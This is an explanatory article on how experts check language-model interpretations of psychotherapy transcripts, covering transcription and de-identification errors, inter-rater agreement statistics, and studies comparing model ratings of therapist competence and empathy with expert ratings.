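# Checking language-model interpretations of psychotherapy conversations by expert review

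## What a model says about a therapy session, and what there is to check

Researchers, supervisors and clinics study recordings of psychotherapy sessions to find out whether a therapist follows the treatment manual, how a client changes over time, and what belongs in the clinical record. The established method is behavioural coding. *Towards Automated Real-time Evaluation in Text-based Counseling* (2022) describes how trained coders label or score each utterance, or judge the session as a whole, using a coding scheme, which is a set of written rules that defines the labels and when each applies.

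Coding by hand is slow, and most therapy goes unexamined. Large language models, programs that generate text in response to written instructions, can now do much of the same work from a written transcript of the session. They label utterances, score sessions, draft progress notes and write feedback for therapists. Some of their output is wrong, and people who understand therapy are needed to find out how much. What these reviewers have to check depends on the kind of claim in the output and on how the session was processed before it reached the model.

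### An invented example

In a therapy session, a client says, "I stopped going to the group. It's fine. I don't think anyone noticed." A model writes in its summary that the client has stopped attending the group, believes nobody noticed, and feels rejected.

The claim about attendance restates something the client said, so anyone with the transcript can confirm it. Strictly, the transcript shows only that the client reported stopping, and a cautious clinician would write "reports having stopped". The group's register would show whether the client did stop. A checker can also use the transcript to confirm the claim about nobody noticing, as long as the summary presents it as the client's belief. The checker could reject "nobody noticed the client's absence" from the transcript alone, because it states the client's guess about other people as fact.

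The claim that the client feels rejected is a reader's inference, and it may be a good one. But the same words would fit a client who is relieved to be out of a group that never suited them, or one whose depression has emptied most of their week, and "it's fine" could be evasive or true. Choosing between these readings takes clinical judgement, which draws on earlier sessions, the client's history and the way the client spoke. Two competent clinicians may well choose differently, and rereading the transcript will not show which of them is right.

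### From the recording to the output

In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate real therapy sessions. Their main dataset was 318 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions, with people who had schizophrenia or another disorder involving psychosis. The researchers transcribed the audio with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, to find and mask names and other identifiers. They then cleaned the text, combined it with a list of rating items in a prompt, and collected the model's ratings. Errors can enter at each of these steps and carry over into the later ones.

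An automatically recorded file may not contain a therapy session. In *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets*, Mor Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues (2025) examined about 22,000 transcripts from American behavioural-health programmes. The transcripts were collected through the platform of Eleos Health, a company with which some of the authors are affiliated. They included answering machines, brief case-management calls and a rap song. The researchers had a language model sort 850 of the transcripts, and it classed 113 as something other than a session.

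Transcription quality is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, found an average rate of 25% across 100 American college counselling sessions. Later figures for Whisper-based software are sometimes no better. Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, measured about 27% on German therapy sessions, and Hwang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) measured 25% on psychiatric interviews. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a rate of 45% for visits to primary care doctors. Two other papers report better results. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks*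 (2025) reports 97 to 99% accuracy in therapy sessions, and Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, report an error rate of 9.4% in six simulated interviews.

Some of this spread comes from differences in how errors were counted. Gülegen and colleagues deleted filler words and wrote out contractions in both versions before comparing them. The figures of 97 and 99% come from a sample of 2,000 words. The 45% figure includes mismatches with the placeholders that replaced names in the manual transcripts, and the researchers who reported it think it is too high. A word error rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to how accurate another clinic's transcripts will be.

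The rate also weights all words equally. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, illustrates this with the sentence "my grandmother is dead". Replacing "dead" with "dying" or "lying" gives a 25% error rate either way, though only "lying" loses the sense. In the sessions that Miner and colleagues studied, the software transcribed a therapist's question about plans to "hurt yourself" as "dirt yourself", and a client's intention to "appeal" as an intention to "kill the schools". The client in the invented example speaks thirteen words, so one wrong word gives an error rate of 8%. Changing "stopped" to "started" would reverse the one event the client reports, while changing "the group" to "a group" would do no harm.

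Researchers have tried to measure meaning more directly. Eberhardt and colleagues used a computer to compare the meaning of automatically and manually transcribed sentences. They found an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 is identical, and concluded that the core content survived. That is good evidence about sessions overall, but one sentence with its meaning reversed would hardly change the average. In *WER is Unaware*, a 2025 paper on patient dialogue, annotators grade each error by whether it would change their understanding of the patient's condition, and how seriously. Accuracy can be uneven among the sentences with the most at stake. For 97 sentences about harm to self or others, Miner and colleagues found a mean error rate of 34% but a median of 16%. At least half the sentences therefore had error rates of 16% or less, while some were entirely wrong.

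Software must also work out who is speaking. Xiao, Imel and colleagues (2015), in *Rate My Therapist*, could automatically identify the counsellor in only 75.5% of their sessions, and treated all speech in the rest as the counsellor's. Newer software still confuses speakers. Mor Naim and colleagues had people review 100 transcripts and found clear errors in 36, most often a confusion of therapist and client. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) notes that in medical consultations, such a swap can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding. In the invented session, if the transcript attributed "It's fine" to the therapist, the therapist would seem to brush aside the loss the client disclosed, and a model scoring the therapist's empathy would give a lower score. Eberhardt and colleagues reduced the risk by having assistants select a sample of each person's voice,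 at least ten seconds long, for the software to match.

De-identification removes details that could reveal who the client is, but it misses some identifying words and removes useful ones. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on medical notes. On a set of referral letters, the tool Presidio in its standard form caught 76% of the identifying words, but about five in six of the words it removed identified nobody. For each of several tools, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrongful removals. Between 3% and 89% of these altered clinically relevant information, depending on the tool and the notes, and physicians rated most of those alterations as serious.

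Therapy transcripts may well be harder to de-identify than letters. According to *DialogPII* (2026), the common standards for what counts as an identifier target formal medical documents and suit conversation less well. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) adds that people in therapy often reveal who they are indirectly, which software that looks for names will miss. Removing identifiers affects a model's answers in partly predictable ways. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, a study of medical notes, GPT-4 found fewer of the true cases of housing instability after de-identification, but a larger share of the cases it flagged were correct. Placeholders that keep a person's role, such as "[HUSBAND]", preserve some of the meaning. If the invented client had named the group, replacing the name with "[ORGANIZATION]" would leave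 the reader unable to tell whether it was a relapse-prevention group or a choir, which would weaken the inference about rejection.

Pillai and colleagues then cleaned the transcripts by removing fillers such as "um" and short therapist responses such as "Okay." and "Yeah." Whisper does some of this automatically. Hwang and colleagues found that it failed to transcribe the filler words that often mark a patient's hesitation. Cleaned text is easier to process, but cleaning removes much of the evidence for one item on the rating scale that Pillai and colleagues used, which concerns whether the therapist spoke without frequent hesitations. Another item concerns whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, and there was no evidence for it because the researchers had not kept the audio. They acknowledge that the missing audio may explain part of the gap between model and expert ratings.

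What remains goes into the prompt, along with the items and instructions on how to format the answer. Design choices here change the result. Pillai and colleagues tried giving the model all 60 items at once or as few as six, and having it extract evidence before scoring or justify a score afterwards. Eberhardt and colleagues, whose model could process only limited text, cut the transcripts into pieces of up to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and required only a number from 0 to 100 for each item. If the client mentions the group in one piece and the therapist comes back to it in another, no single rating reflects both. The software that Gülegen and colleagues tested condenses each five-minute stretch separately and builds the report from the condensed versions, so a detail lost in condensing is unlikely to appear in the report. Even with a perfect transcript, the model can omit, distort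 or invent material.

### Labels, scores, summaries and feedback

The smallest output is a label on one utterance. Many labels in this field come from motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the therapist helps clients voice their own reasons for change. Suppose the therapist in the invented session answers, "Part of you hoped somebody would." A coder would probably label that a reflection, a statement that offers the client's meaning back. COSAP's *Motivational Interviewing Skills Code (MISC) 2.1* prescribes two passes through an entire session, one for the therapist and one for the client, with overall ratings as well as counts of specific behaviours. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* is shorter and measures fidelity, which is how closely and competently a therapist follows the treatment. A MITI coder makes a single pass through a 20-minute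 segment and does not code the client's own statements about changing.

Someone has to decide where an utterance ends before anyone can label it. The invented client's words could be one utterance or three. In *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021), coders divided some of the sessions into utterances themselves. Because the units were not fixed, the researchers used the number of times each label occurred in a session. A model and a coder can agree on that number even if they applied the label to different sentences.

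Other outputs score the whole session. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which is commonly used to rate CBT, has 11 items that add up to a total score between 0 and 66 (*An Automated Quality Evaluation Framework of Psychotherapy Conversations with Local Quality Estimates*, 2021). The Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis (CTS-Psy), which Pillai and colleagues used, has 60 narrower items, such as whether the therapist and client set an agenda. A therapist also gets the point for an item when it was appropriate to leave that step out. A score of 1 for engaging the client in a role play can therefore be correct even if no role play took place, and a checker who didn't know this rule would count it as an error.

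Two further schemes concern the client's inner process and the relationship between client and therapist. The Experiencing Scale rates how far a client's speech draws on inner feeling, in seven stages from detached reports of events to exploration of feelings that leads to new understanding. "I stopped going to the group. It's fine" would rate low. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* examines the use of models to code speech on this scale. The Working Alliance Inventory is a questionnaire about whether client and therapist agree on the goals and tasks of therapy and how strong their bond is. Clients and therapists usually complete it themselves, though there is a version for outside observers.

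Summaries, including progress notes, mix all the kinds of claim in the invented example, often within one sentence. Written feedback also makes recommendations. Pillai and colleagues had their model write one sentence of praise, then one suggestion for each of the three specific skill areas with the lowest scores. A supervisor has to check whether each suggestion is good advice and whether the low score that prompted it was right, since sensible advice about homework is of no use to a therapist who handled homework well.

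### Reliability, validity and the object of the check

A rating is reliable if the same material gets the same rating from a second rater, from the same rater a month later, or from the same model on another run. It is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A reliable rating may not be valid. For example, a model that inferred rejection whenever someone said "it's fine" would be perfectly consistent, but it would often be wrong.

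Pillai and colleagues offer evidence of both reliability and validity. They ran their best configuration three times over the same 318 sessions, and about 90% of the 19,080 labels stayed the same. (Agreement between human experts needs a correction for chance, which the next section explains.) To test validity, they used a separate trial in which one therapist delivered both CBT and a supportive treatment without CBT. Across 102 sessions, the model's scores were higher for CBT on all five of the specific skills, and four of the differences were statistically significant. So the scores respond to what happens in the sessions. However, distinguishing CBT from another treatment is a coarse test, which a model could pass partly by detecting talk of homework. No expert had rated those sessions, so the result cannot show whether any particular score was correct.

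Such work is a validation study, which uses a sample of sessions to estimate how well a system performs in general. Sign-off is a separate check in which a clinician reads one note before it enters the record and decides whether it is right about that client. A system with an excellent average can still write "feels rejected" about someone who is relieved, and a clinician who corrects that sentence learns almost nothing about the next thousand notes. The validation study applies to the setup that the researchers tested, and a clinic that changes its transcription software, prompt or model has a somewhat different system.

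Both kinds of check also depend on what material the expert has. The supervisors in the study by Pillai and colleagues rated transcripts, the same sort of material that the model received. If Whisper had transcribed "stopped" as "started", both the expert and the model would have been misled, and their agreement would have looked like accuracy. Gülegen and colleagues instead compared their reports with the original audio. One of their simulated patients correctly spelled "radio" backwards, a test of concentration, but the transcript kept only three of the five letters, so the patient appeared to have failed.

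## How far experts agree with one another

Researchers usually judge a model's output by comparing it with an expert's judgement of the same material. The result is hard to interpret unless they also know how often a second expert would disagree with the first. If two supervisors who score the same session often differ by two points, a model that differs from one of them by two points may be no worse than the other supervisor.

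### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high just because a label is rare. Suppose two experts mark each of 100 utterances "yes" or "no" for whether the client expresses a feeling of rejection, and they agree on 90. If few of the utterances express rejection, most of those 90 will be ones that no one would mark "yes", such as remarks about parking.

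Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It suits two raters who sort items into categories, and the formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts label the same 100 utterances "yes" or "no" and agree on 90, their raw agreement is 0.90. Kappa adjusts this for chance agreement, which is how often they would agree if each gave out labels at random but at their own usual rate. If each expert marks "yes" on 10 utterances, both would say "yes" by chance on 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1) and "no" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is then 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each marks "yes" on 50 utterances, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. With the rare label, the experts agree on only 5 of the 15 utterances that at least one of them marked "yes", compared with 45 of 55 with the common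 label.

Rare labels also make kappa unstable. If one expert changes a single "no" to match a colleague's "yes", kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.52 for the rare label and from 0.80 to 0.82 for the common one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran into this problem when they coded political texts for 14 labels taken from published studies. For each of the four labels that applied to fewer than 14% of the texts, the three coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.45. Talk of suicide is also rare in most therapy transcripts, so a low kappa for a suicide label needs to be read alongside the raw counts.

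Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scores. Unweighted kappa counts all disagreements equally, whether two experts give scores of 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. Quadratic weights count each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, given the overall mix of labels. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) chose it because it allows for more than two raters, missing ratings, and either categories or ordered scores. This makes it useful when no single expert has time to code every session.

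The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual choice for numerical scores, such as a total on a therapist competence scale. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between sessions rather than differences between raters. One version applies to a single rater and another to the average of several. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, which is a different task from rating therapy. The ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of all three. The second figure can be calculated from the first, because the average of k raters has an ICC of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the single-rater ICC. Here that is 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525.

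Researchers often use cut-offs to label these numbers. Jafari and colleagues followed guidelines under which an ICC below 0.40 is poor, an ICC of at least 0.75 is excellent, and an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. Such cut-offs are conventions that don't account for how hard the task is. Researchers can instead measure how well experts agree on each question and compare everyone else against that level.

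### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) took this approach with 200 text conversations, none of them therapy sessions, in which one party shares a personal problem and the other offers support. The problems ranged from socially awkward incidents to self-harm, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

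The 2025 preprint by Kumar and colleagues sets out the design. The researchers drew 50 conversations from each of four collections and rated them with the framework that belonged to that collection:

- Empathetic Dialogues, a set of short chats between crowdworkers, has three questions on a five-point scale.
- EPITOME, which pairs Reddit posts about mental health with a single reply, has three questions on a three-point scale.
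- Perceived Empathy, which pairs people's accounts of a difficult situation with a written response, has nine questions on a seven-point scale.
- Lend an Ear, a set of longer exchanges about trouble at work in which only the supporter was human, has six questions on a five-point scale.

Even the Lend an Ear conversations have a median length of only 385 words, which is a few minutes of a therapy session.

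The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar whom one of the professors had trained. Each gave 1,050 ratings. The crowdworkers, who were recruited online and paid by the task, gave 2,844 ratings in total, and the researchers averaged their ratings where a conversation had more than one. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. The three models gave similar ratings, so the main analysis uses only Gemini's.

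Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The table shows eight of the questions. Its first column of figures gives the median kappa of the three expert pairs, and the other two give the kappa of Gemini and the crowd against the experts' median rating.

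| What the question concerns | Expert pairs | Gemini | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
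| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The experts agreed most about behaviour visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed least about whether a reply conveyed understanding, which requires guessing what the writer meant and how the reader would take it. Kumar and colleagues draw this contrast, and it matches the difference between restating what a client said and inferring that the client feels rejected.

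Fluency does not fit the pattern, because its kappa was low even though judging whether a reply is easy to read takes little inference. The researchers attribute this to loose definitions. Another possible reason is that nearly all the replies were fluent, which would raise chance agreement and lower kappa, as with the rare label above.

Gemini generally did well on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between expert–expert and expert–model agreement was 0.67, while the correlation between expert–expert and expert–crowd agreement was 0.17. The most important exception in practice is the question about dismissing emotions, because a supervisor would particularly want to know when a therapist does this. Gemini's agreement with the experts on that question was little better than chance.

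Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In nearly half of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the same reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts read as dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. Four crowdworkers put that reply in four different categories. However, for six questions in the Perceived Empathy set, the people who had received the support also rated it. Their ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than to the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both sets of lay ratings, though they have no direct evidence of it.

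The same data show how much the F1 score, which many papers on models report instead of kappa, can depend on the choice of cutoff. F1 treats one set of labels as the truth and combines the share of true cases that a rater found with the share of the rater's flagged cases that were true. To apply it to a seven-point scale, researchers must choose which ratings count as "yes". When they compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make the person feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to about 95 out of 100 depending on that choice.

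### Whether the model was near expert level

Kumar and colleagues describe the models as having "near-expert reliability". Gemini's figure of 0.60 is not comparable with the experts' 0.58, so it does not show that Gemini was slightly better than an expert. The preprint compares each expert with one other expert, but it compares Gemini with the median of all three. A median is less noisy than one person's rating because a single odd score cannot move it far. The abstract of the journal article gives the same numbers of ratings and draws the same conclusion about the models.

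A rough calculation gives the size of the advantage. Suppose each expert's rating is a judgement shared by all experts plus an individual error. If the shared judgement accounts for 58% of the variance, kappa between two experts will be 0.58. Averaging three experts' ratings leaves the shared variance unchanged and cuts the error variance from 42% to 14%, so the average has 72% of the variance of a single expert's ratings. With quadratic weights and equally strict raters, kappa is twice the covariance of the two sets of ratings divided by the sum of their variances. A fourth expert of the same quality would therefore reach a kappa of 2 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.72), or about 0.67, against the average of the other three. Using the median instead lowers this to about 0.66, because the median removes slightly less error.

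By this estimate, Gemini's agreement of 0.60 was somewhat lower than a fourth expert's would be. The same estimate puts its agreement with a single expert at about 0.53, compared with 0.58 between experts. The assumptions are crude, since real experts differ in strictness, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Other features of the design affect the comparison between Gemini and the experts in different ways. Gemini's prompt included three example conversations with expert scores, which showed it how these experts used the scale. The experts had only a brief overview of the frameworks and no joint training, and Kumar and colleagues think that trained coders would agree better. But one expert had taught another, which may have made their ratings more alike than those of two strangers. "Near-expert" is a fair description of the average if it means a little worse than these three people, but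 it does not hold for every question, as the result on dismissing emotions shows.

A fairer design compares agreement between two humans with agreement between a human and the model. *DeepSurvey (2026)*, which concerns automatically written survey articles, does this and reports a kappa of 0.70 between two human experts and 0.65 between a human and the model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) makes the comparison a statistical test. It sets aside one human rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or the excluded rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A model passes if it does at least as well as half or more of the humans, after a small allowance for being cheaper. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The public data from Kumar and colleagues just meet these minimums, with three experts and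 50 conversations per framework.

Calderon and colleagues require the same people to rate every item, which few clinics could arrange. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. Their test replaces one randomly chosen human label per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each model. Models could fail even when the human raters agreed closely. On a dataset called Loneliness, the human raters reached an alpha of 0.90, but substituting any model's label for one of theirs reduced it to 0.61 or lower. A model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement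 is below 0.2.

### Who counts as an expert

All these comparisons depend on who the experts are. Kumar and colleagues relied on communication scholars, while Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists rate chatbot answers. Paunov, Weck and colleagues (2024), in *Competence Ratings in Psychotherapy Training*, tested whether clinical qualifications make a difference. They used 359 videos of psychology students, mostly undergraduates, practising CBT tasks with people trained to play depressed patients.

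Three pairs of raters scored the videos. One pair were licensed CBT therapists with 8 and 14 years of practice. The other two pairs were final-year graduate students in psychology. One student pair attended a five-hour workshop and then met regularly with a supervisor throughout the project. The other had half as much initial training and discussed their ratings without a supervisor.

On the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a measure of therapist competence, the ICC was 0.72 for the therapists, 0.78 for the supervised students and 0.66 for the unsupervised students. For empathy, it was 0.67 for the therapists and the supervised students but 0.39 for the unsupervised students. These ICCs are for the average of two raters' scores. By the formula given earlier, 0.72 for a pair corresponds to about 0.56 for one therapist rating alone, which is the relevant figure for a clinic with only one supervisor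 to check a model.

The supervised students also agreed closely with the therapists, with an ICC of 0.86 between the two pairs' average competence scores and almost identical means of 2.69 and 2.68 out of 6. The unsupervised students gave a higher mean score of 3.42. Supervision therefore seems to matter more than a licence, at least for this task. The evidence is limited despite the 359 videos, because each group contained only two people, and the 95% confidence interval for the therapists' 0.72 runs from 0.13 to 0.88. The supervised students also had a longer workshop than the unsupervised ones, so the effect of the supervision meetings is hard to isolate.

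The same two supervisors trained the raters, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared way of using the scale. Raters from another clinic, with equal experience but different habits, might agree with neither group. Real therapy is also less tidy than a 20-minute role play. In another study, six experienced raters independently scored 25 recordings of trainees treating clients, and their agreement was low on both the revised Cognitive Therapy Scale and a newer one.

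Agreement can also change during a project. The unsupervised students' agreement gradually declined as they worked through the videos. The therapists' agreement improved over roughly the first 140 videos and then fell. A reliability figure from the start of a long rating project may therefore no longer hold by the end.

People with very little training do worse, but how much worse depends on the question. The crowdworkers who rated EPITOME, with up to an hour of training, agreed well with the communication experts on expressions of warmth but poorly on whether a reply conveyed understanding. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, found a similar weakness in ratings of chatbot replies to Reddit posts. When two clinically trained raters both judged that a reply endorsed the user's own view of events, a majority of lay raters noticed it in only 60% of cases. Lay raters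 may be adequate for checking whether a therapist asked a question or set homework, but they are a poor choice for judging behaviour that sounds supportive and may not be.

### Whether a label that divides experts can be validated

A sceptic could argue from kappas of 0.3 or 0.4 on inferred labels that nobody can validate a model's labels of this kind, however good the model is. Validating a label means showing that it is correct, and expert judgement is the only available standard for deciding, for example, whether a client feels rejected. Where experts disagree, their judgement does not single out one correct answer.

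Expert judgement is one of several ways to check an interpretation. A researcher could also ask the client, or test whether scores differ between treatments, as Pillai and colleagues did with CBT and supportive therapy. But clients may not know or say what they feel, and a difference between treatments does not show that any one label is right, so an expert reading is still the best standard available for most utterances in most transcripts.

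The inference from expert disagreement to there being no correct answer is weaker, because kappa summarises a whole set of items and disagreement is seldom spread evenly across them. Nakamura and colleagues separated the texts on which two of their coders agreed from those on which they split, and compared 13 models with the third coder. For the more reliable labels, the models matched that coder on about 89% of the agreed texts and 66% of the contested ones. A label with a mediocre kappa can therefore have many clear instances on which researchers can check a model. The argument that there is no correct answer applies to the contested instances, and there are three main replies to it.

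#### Clearer rules

Experts may disagree because the coding scheme is vague. Nakamura and colleagues' coders had an alpha of about 0.27 on one label. After the team wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the coders coded the same texts again and alpha rose to 0.64, though some of the gain may have come from having seen the texts before. Several models came close to that level, but two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions. In *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018) found that experts who departed from the consensus about specific therapist behaviours also gave more discrepant competence scores. If that link is causal, agreeing on what counts as each behaviour should bring competence scores closer together.

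Rules can also increase agreement while making the codes less meaningful. A scheme could instruct coders to mark rejection whenever a client says that nobody noticed their absence. Every coder would then mark rejection for the client in the invented session, even if the client was glad to leave unnoticed. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanical rule is easy to repeat but may no longer capture the concept.

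#### More raters

If experts differ because each makes random errors, averaging more experts' ratings will give a more reliable result. For the chatbot answers that Jafari and colleagues studied, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists would raise the intraclass correlation (ICC) from 0.269 for a single rater to just above 0.75.

Jafari and colleagues reply that the disagreement was systematic. Raters scored, among other things, whether each answer was clear about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the other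 scored 4. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which represents neither standard, and adding more raters would only estimate the mixture of standards more precisely. Disagreement was also greater for answers about suicide than for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though by only 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale.

This is a good objection to averaging, but the researchers go too far when they call the conflict irreducible. Once the interviews had revealed the two standards, they could have asked separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. Both can be checked in the text, so experts would probably agree on them. The psychiatrists would still disagree about which matters more, but that is a policy decision that ratings can't settle.

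#### Disagreement as information

Some utterances may support more than one reading. If so, disagreement between experts is evidence of that ambiguity, and forcing a single label on the utterance discards it. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 12 of 100 utterances clearly express rejection and experts could defend either reading of another 8, the share that expresses rejection is between 12% and 20%.

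One study uses disagreement between models to find ambiguous texts with little effort. In the tasks with more reliable labels, this disagreement averaged 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 0.5 for texts on which the study's coders were unanimous, and 0.250 for texts on which they were split. A sample of human judgements is still necessary, because the models may all misread a text in the same way. Omar and colleagues show in simulations that a model can pass their test by following the larger of two groups of experts with different perspectives, so a model that passes may still consistently fail to represent the smaller group.

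A range is useful in research on many sessions but not in a note about one client, where the wording has to convey the uncertainty. Two clinicians who disagree about whether the client in the invented session felt rejected could both approve a summary that reads "said it was fine; may have felt rejected". They could also both reject one that states the feeling as fact, since they agree that the transcript doesn't settle the question.

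## How accurate model labels of therapy sessions are

A model that rates therapy sessions for supervisors should ideally agree with them about as well as they agree with one another. In October 2026, Pillai and colleagues tested this on their recordings of CBT for psychosis. Two expert supervisors rated the transcripts of 30 of the 318 sessions on the 60 items of the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, giving 1 if the therapist handled the item appropriately and 0 if not. Both supervisors rated 10 of the sessions, and their kappa over those 600 pairs of ratings was 0.71. The model the researchers eventually chose had a kappa of 0.46 with the supervisors over all 30 sessions.

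Each of these figures compares one set of ratings with one person's ratings. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of three experts, which gave Gemini a benefit from averaging that this model did not have. The model's ratings differed more from the supervisors' ratings than the supervisors' ratings did from each other, although the comparison between supervisors covers only two people and 10 sessions. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small enough to run on local computers, which keeps transcripts private. The researchers did not test any of the strongest current models, which are far larger.

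### Balanced accuracy and the set-up behind it

Pillai and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy of 0.72 for Qwen. Ordinary accuracy is the share of ratings that a model gets right, and it can be misleadingly high when most of the right answers are the same. Suppose the experts marked 1 for the 80 of 100 items that a therapist handled well, and 0 for the other 20. A model that always answers 1 would be 80% accurate but miss all 20 lapses. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of the experts' 1s that the model also marked 1, and the share of their 0s that it also marked 0. For the model that always answers 1, these rates are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. Qwen's score was slightly closer to guessing than to perfect agreement with the experts.

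Splitting the 60 items among ten prompts, each with six related items, and asking for evidence before a score helped it get that far. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a justification that comes after the score cannot change the score. In the evidence-first version, the model copies one or two relevant passages from the transcript, assesses whether they meet the criterion, and then gives a score. In a longer version, a second model critiques each rating and the first model revises it.

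With all 60 items in one prompt, Qwen's balanced accuracy was 0.60 when it scored first and 0.61 when it quoted evidence first. With six items at a time, the figures rose to 0.67 and 0.72. Adding a round of criticism lowered the result to 0.65. Other models responded differently. Gemma4-26B-A4B, a larger Google model, did slightly better with all 60 items (0.69) than with six at a time (0.67) when it quoted evidence first. With all 60 items and a round of criticism, it reached a kappa of 0.50, the highest in the study. The researchers still preferred Qwen, mainly because its average scores were closer to the supervisors'.

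Pillai and colleagues compared 45 set-ups, combining three models, five ways of dividing the scale and three forms of answer. They made this comparison on the same 30 sessions that supply their published results, and had no other rated sessions to check the best set-up on. Luck usually accounts for part of the best score among 45 set-ups, and the researchers advise readers to interpret the results with this in mind. Three runs of the chosen set-up gave balanced accuracies of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and the published figure is the highest of these. Gemma's best balanced accuracy was 0.71.

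The published 95% confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.74, is about as narrow as 1,800 independent ratings would produce. But the ratings come from 30 sessions, and a well-run session tends to get many 1s, so the ratings are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Feedback that experts liked but could not rank

The same system wrote two versions of feedback for therapists. One used only the model's ratings and the evidence it had quoted, while the other also used passages from the therapy manual. Three mental health professionals compared 30 pairs, judging which version would better help the therapist do something different next time and which was clearer. They could also say that there was no difference. Their agreement was close to chance, with an average kappa of 0.15 for the first judgement and −0.02 for clarity. Near-identical texts explain little of this disagreement,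 because the researchers deliberately picked mostly pairs that differed and took only five from the most similar third.

The three professionals also rated individual pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. Both versions averaged 4.62 for actionability and at least 4.2 for clarity and usefulness. Pillai and colleagues conclude that both versions were too good for the experts to distinguish between them. That is plausible, but lenient raters or fluent prose could also produce similarly high scores.

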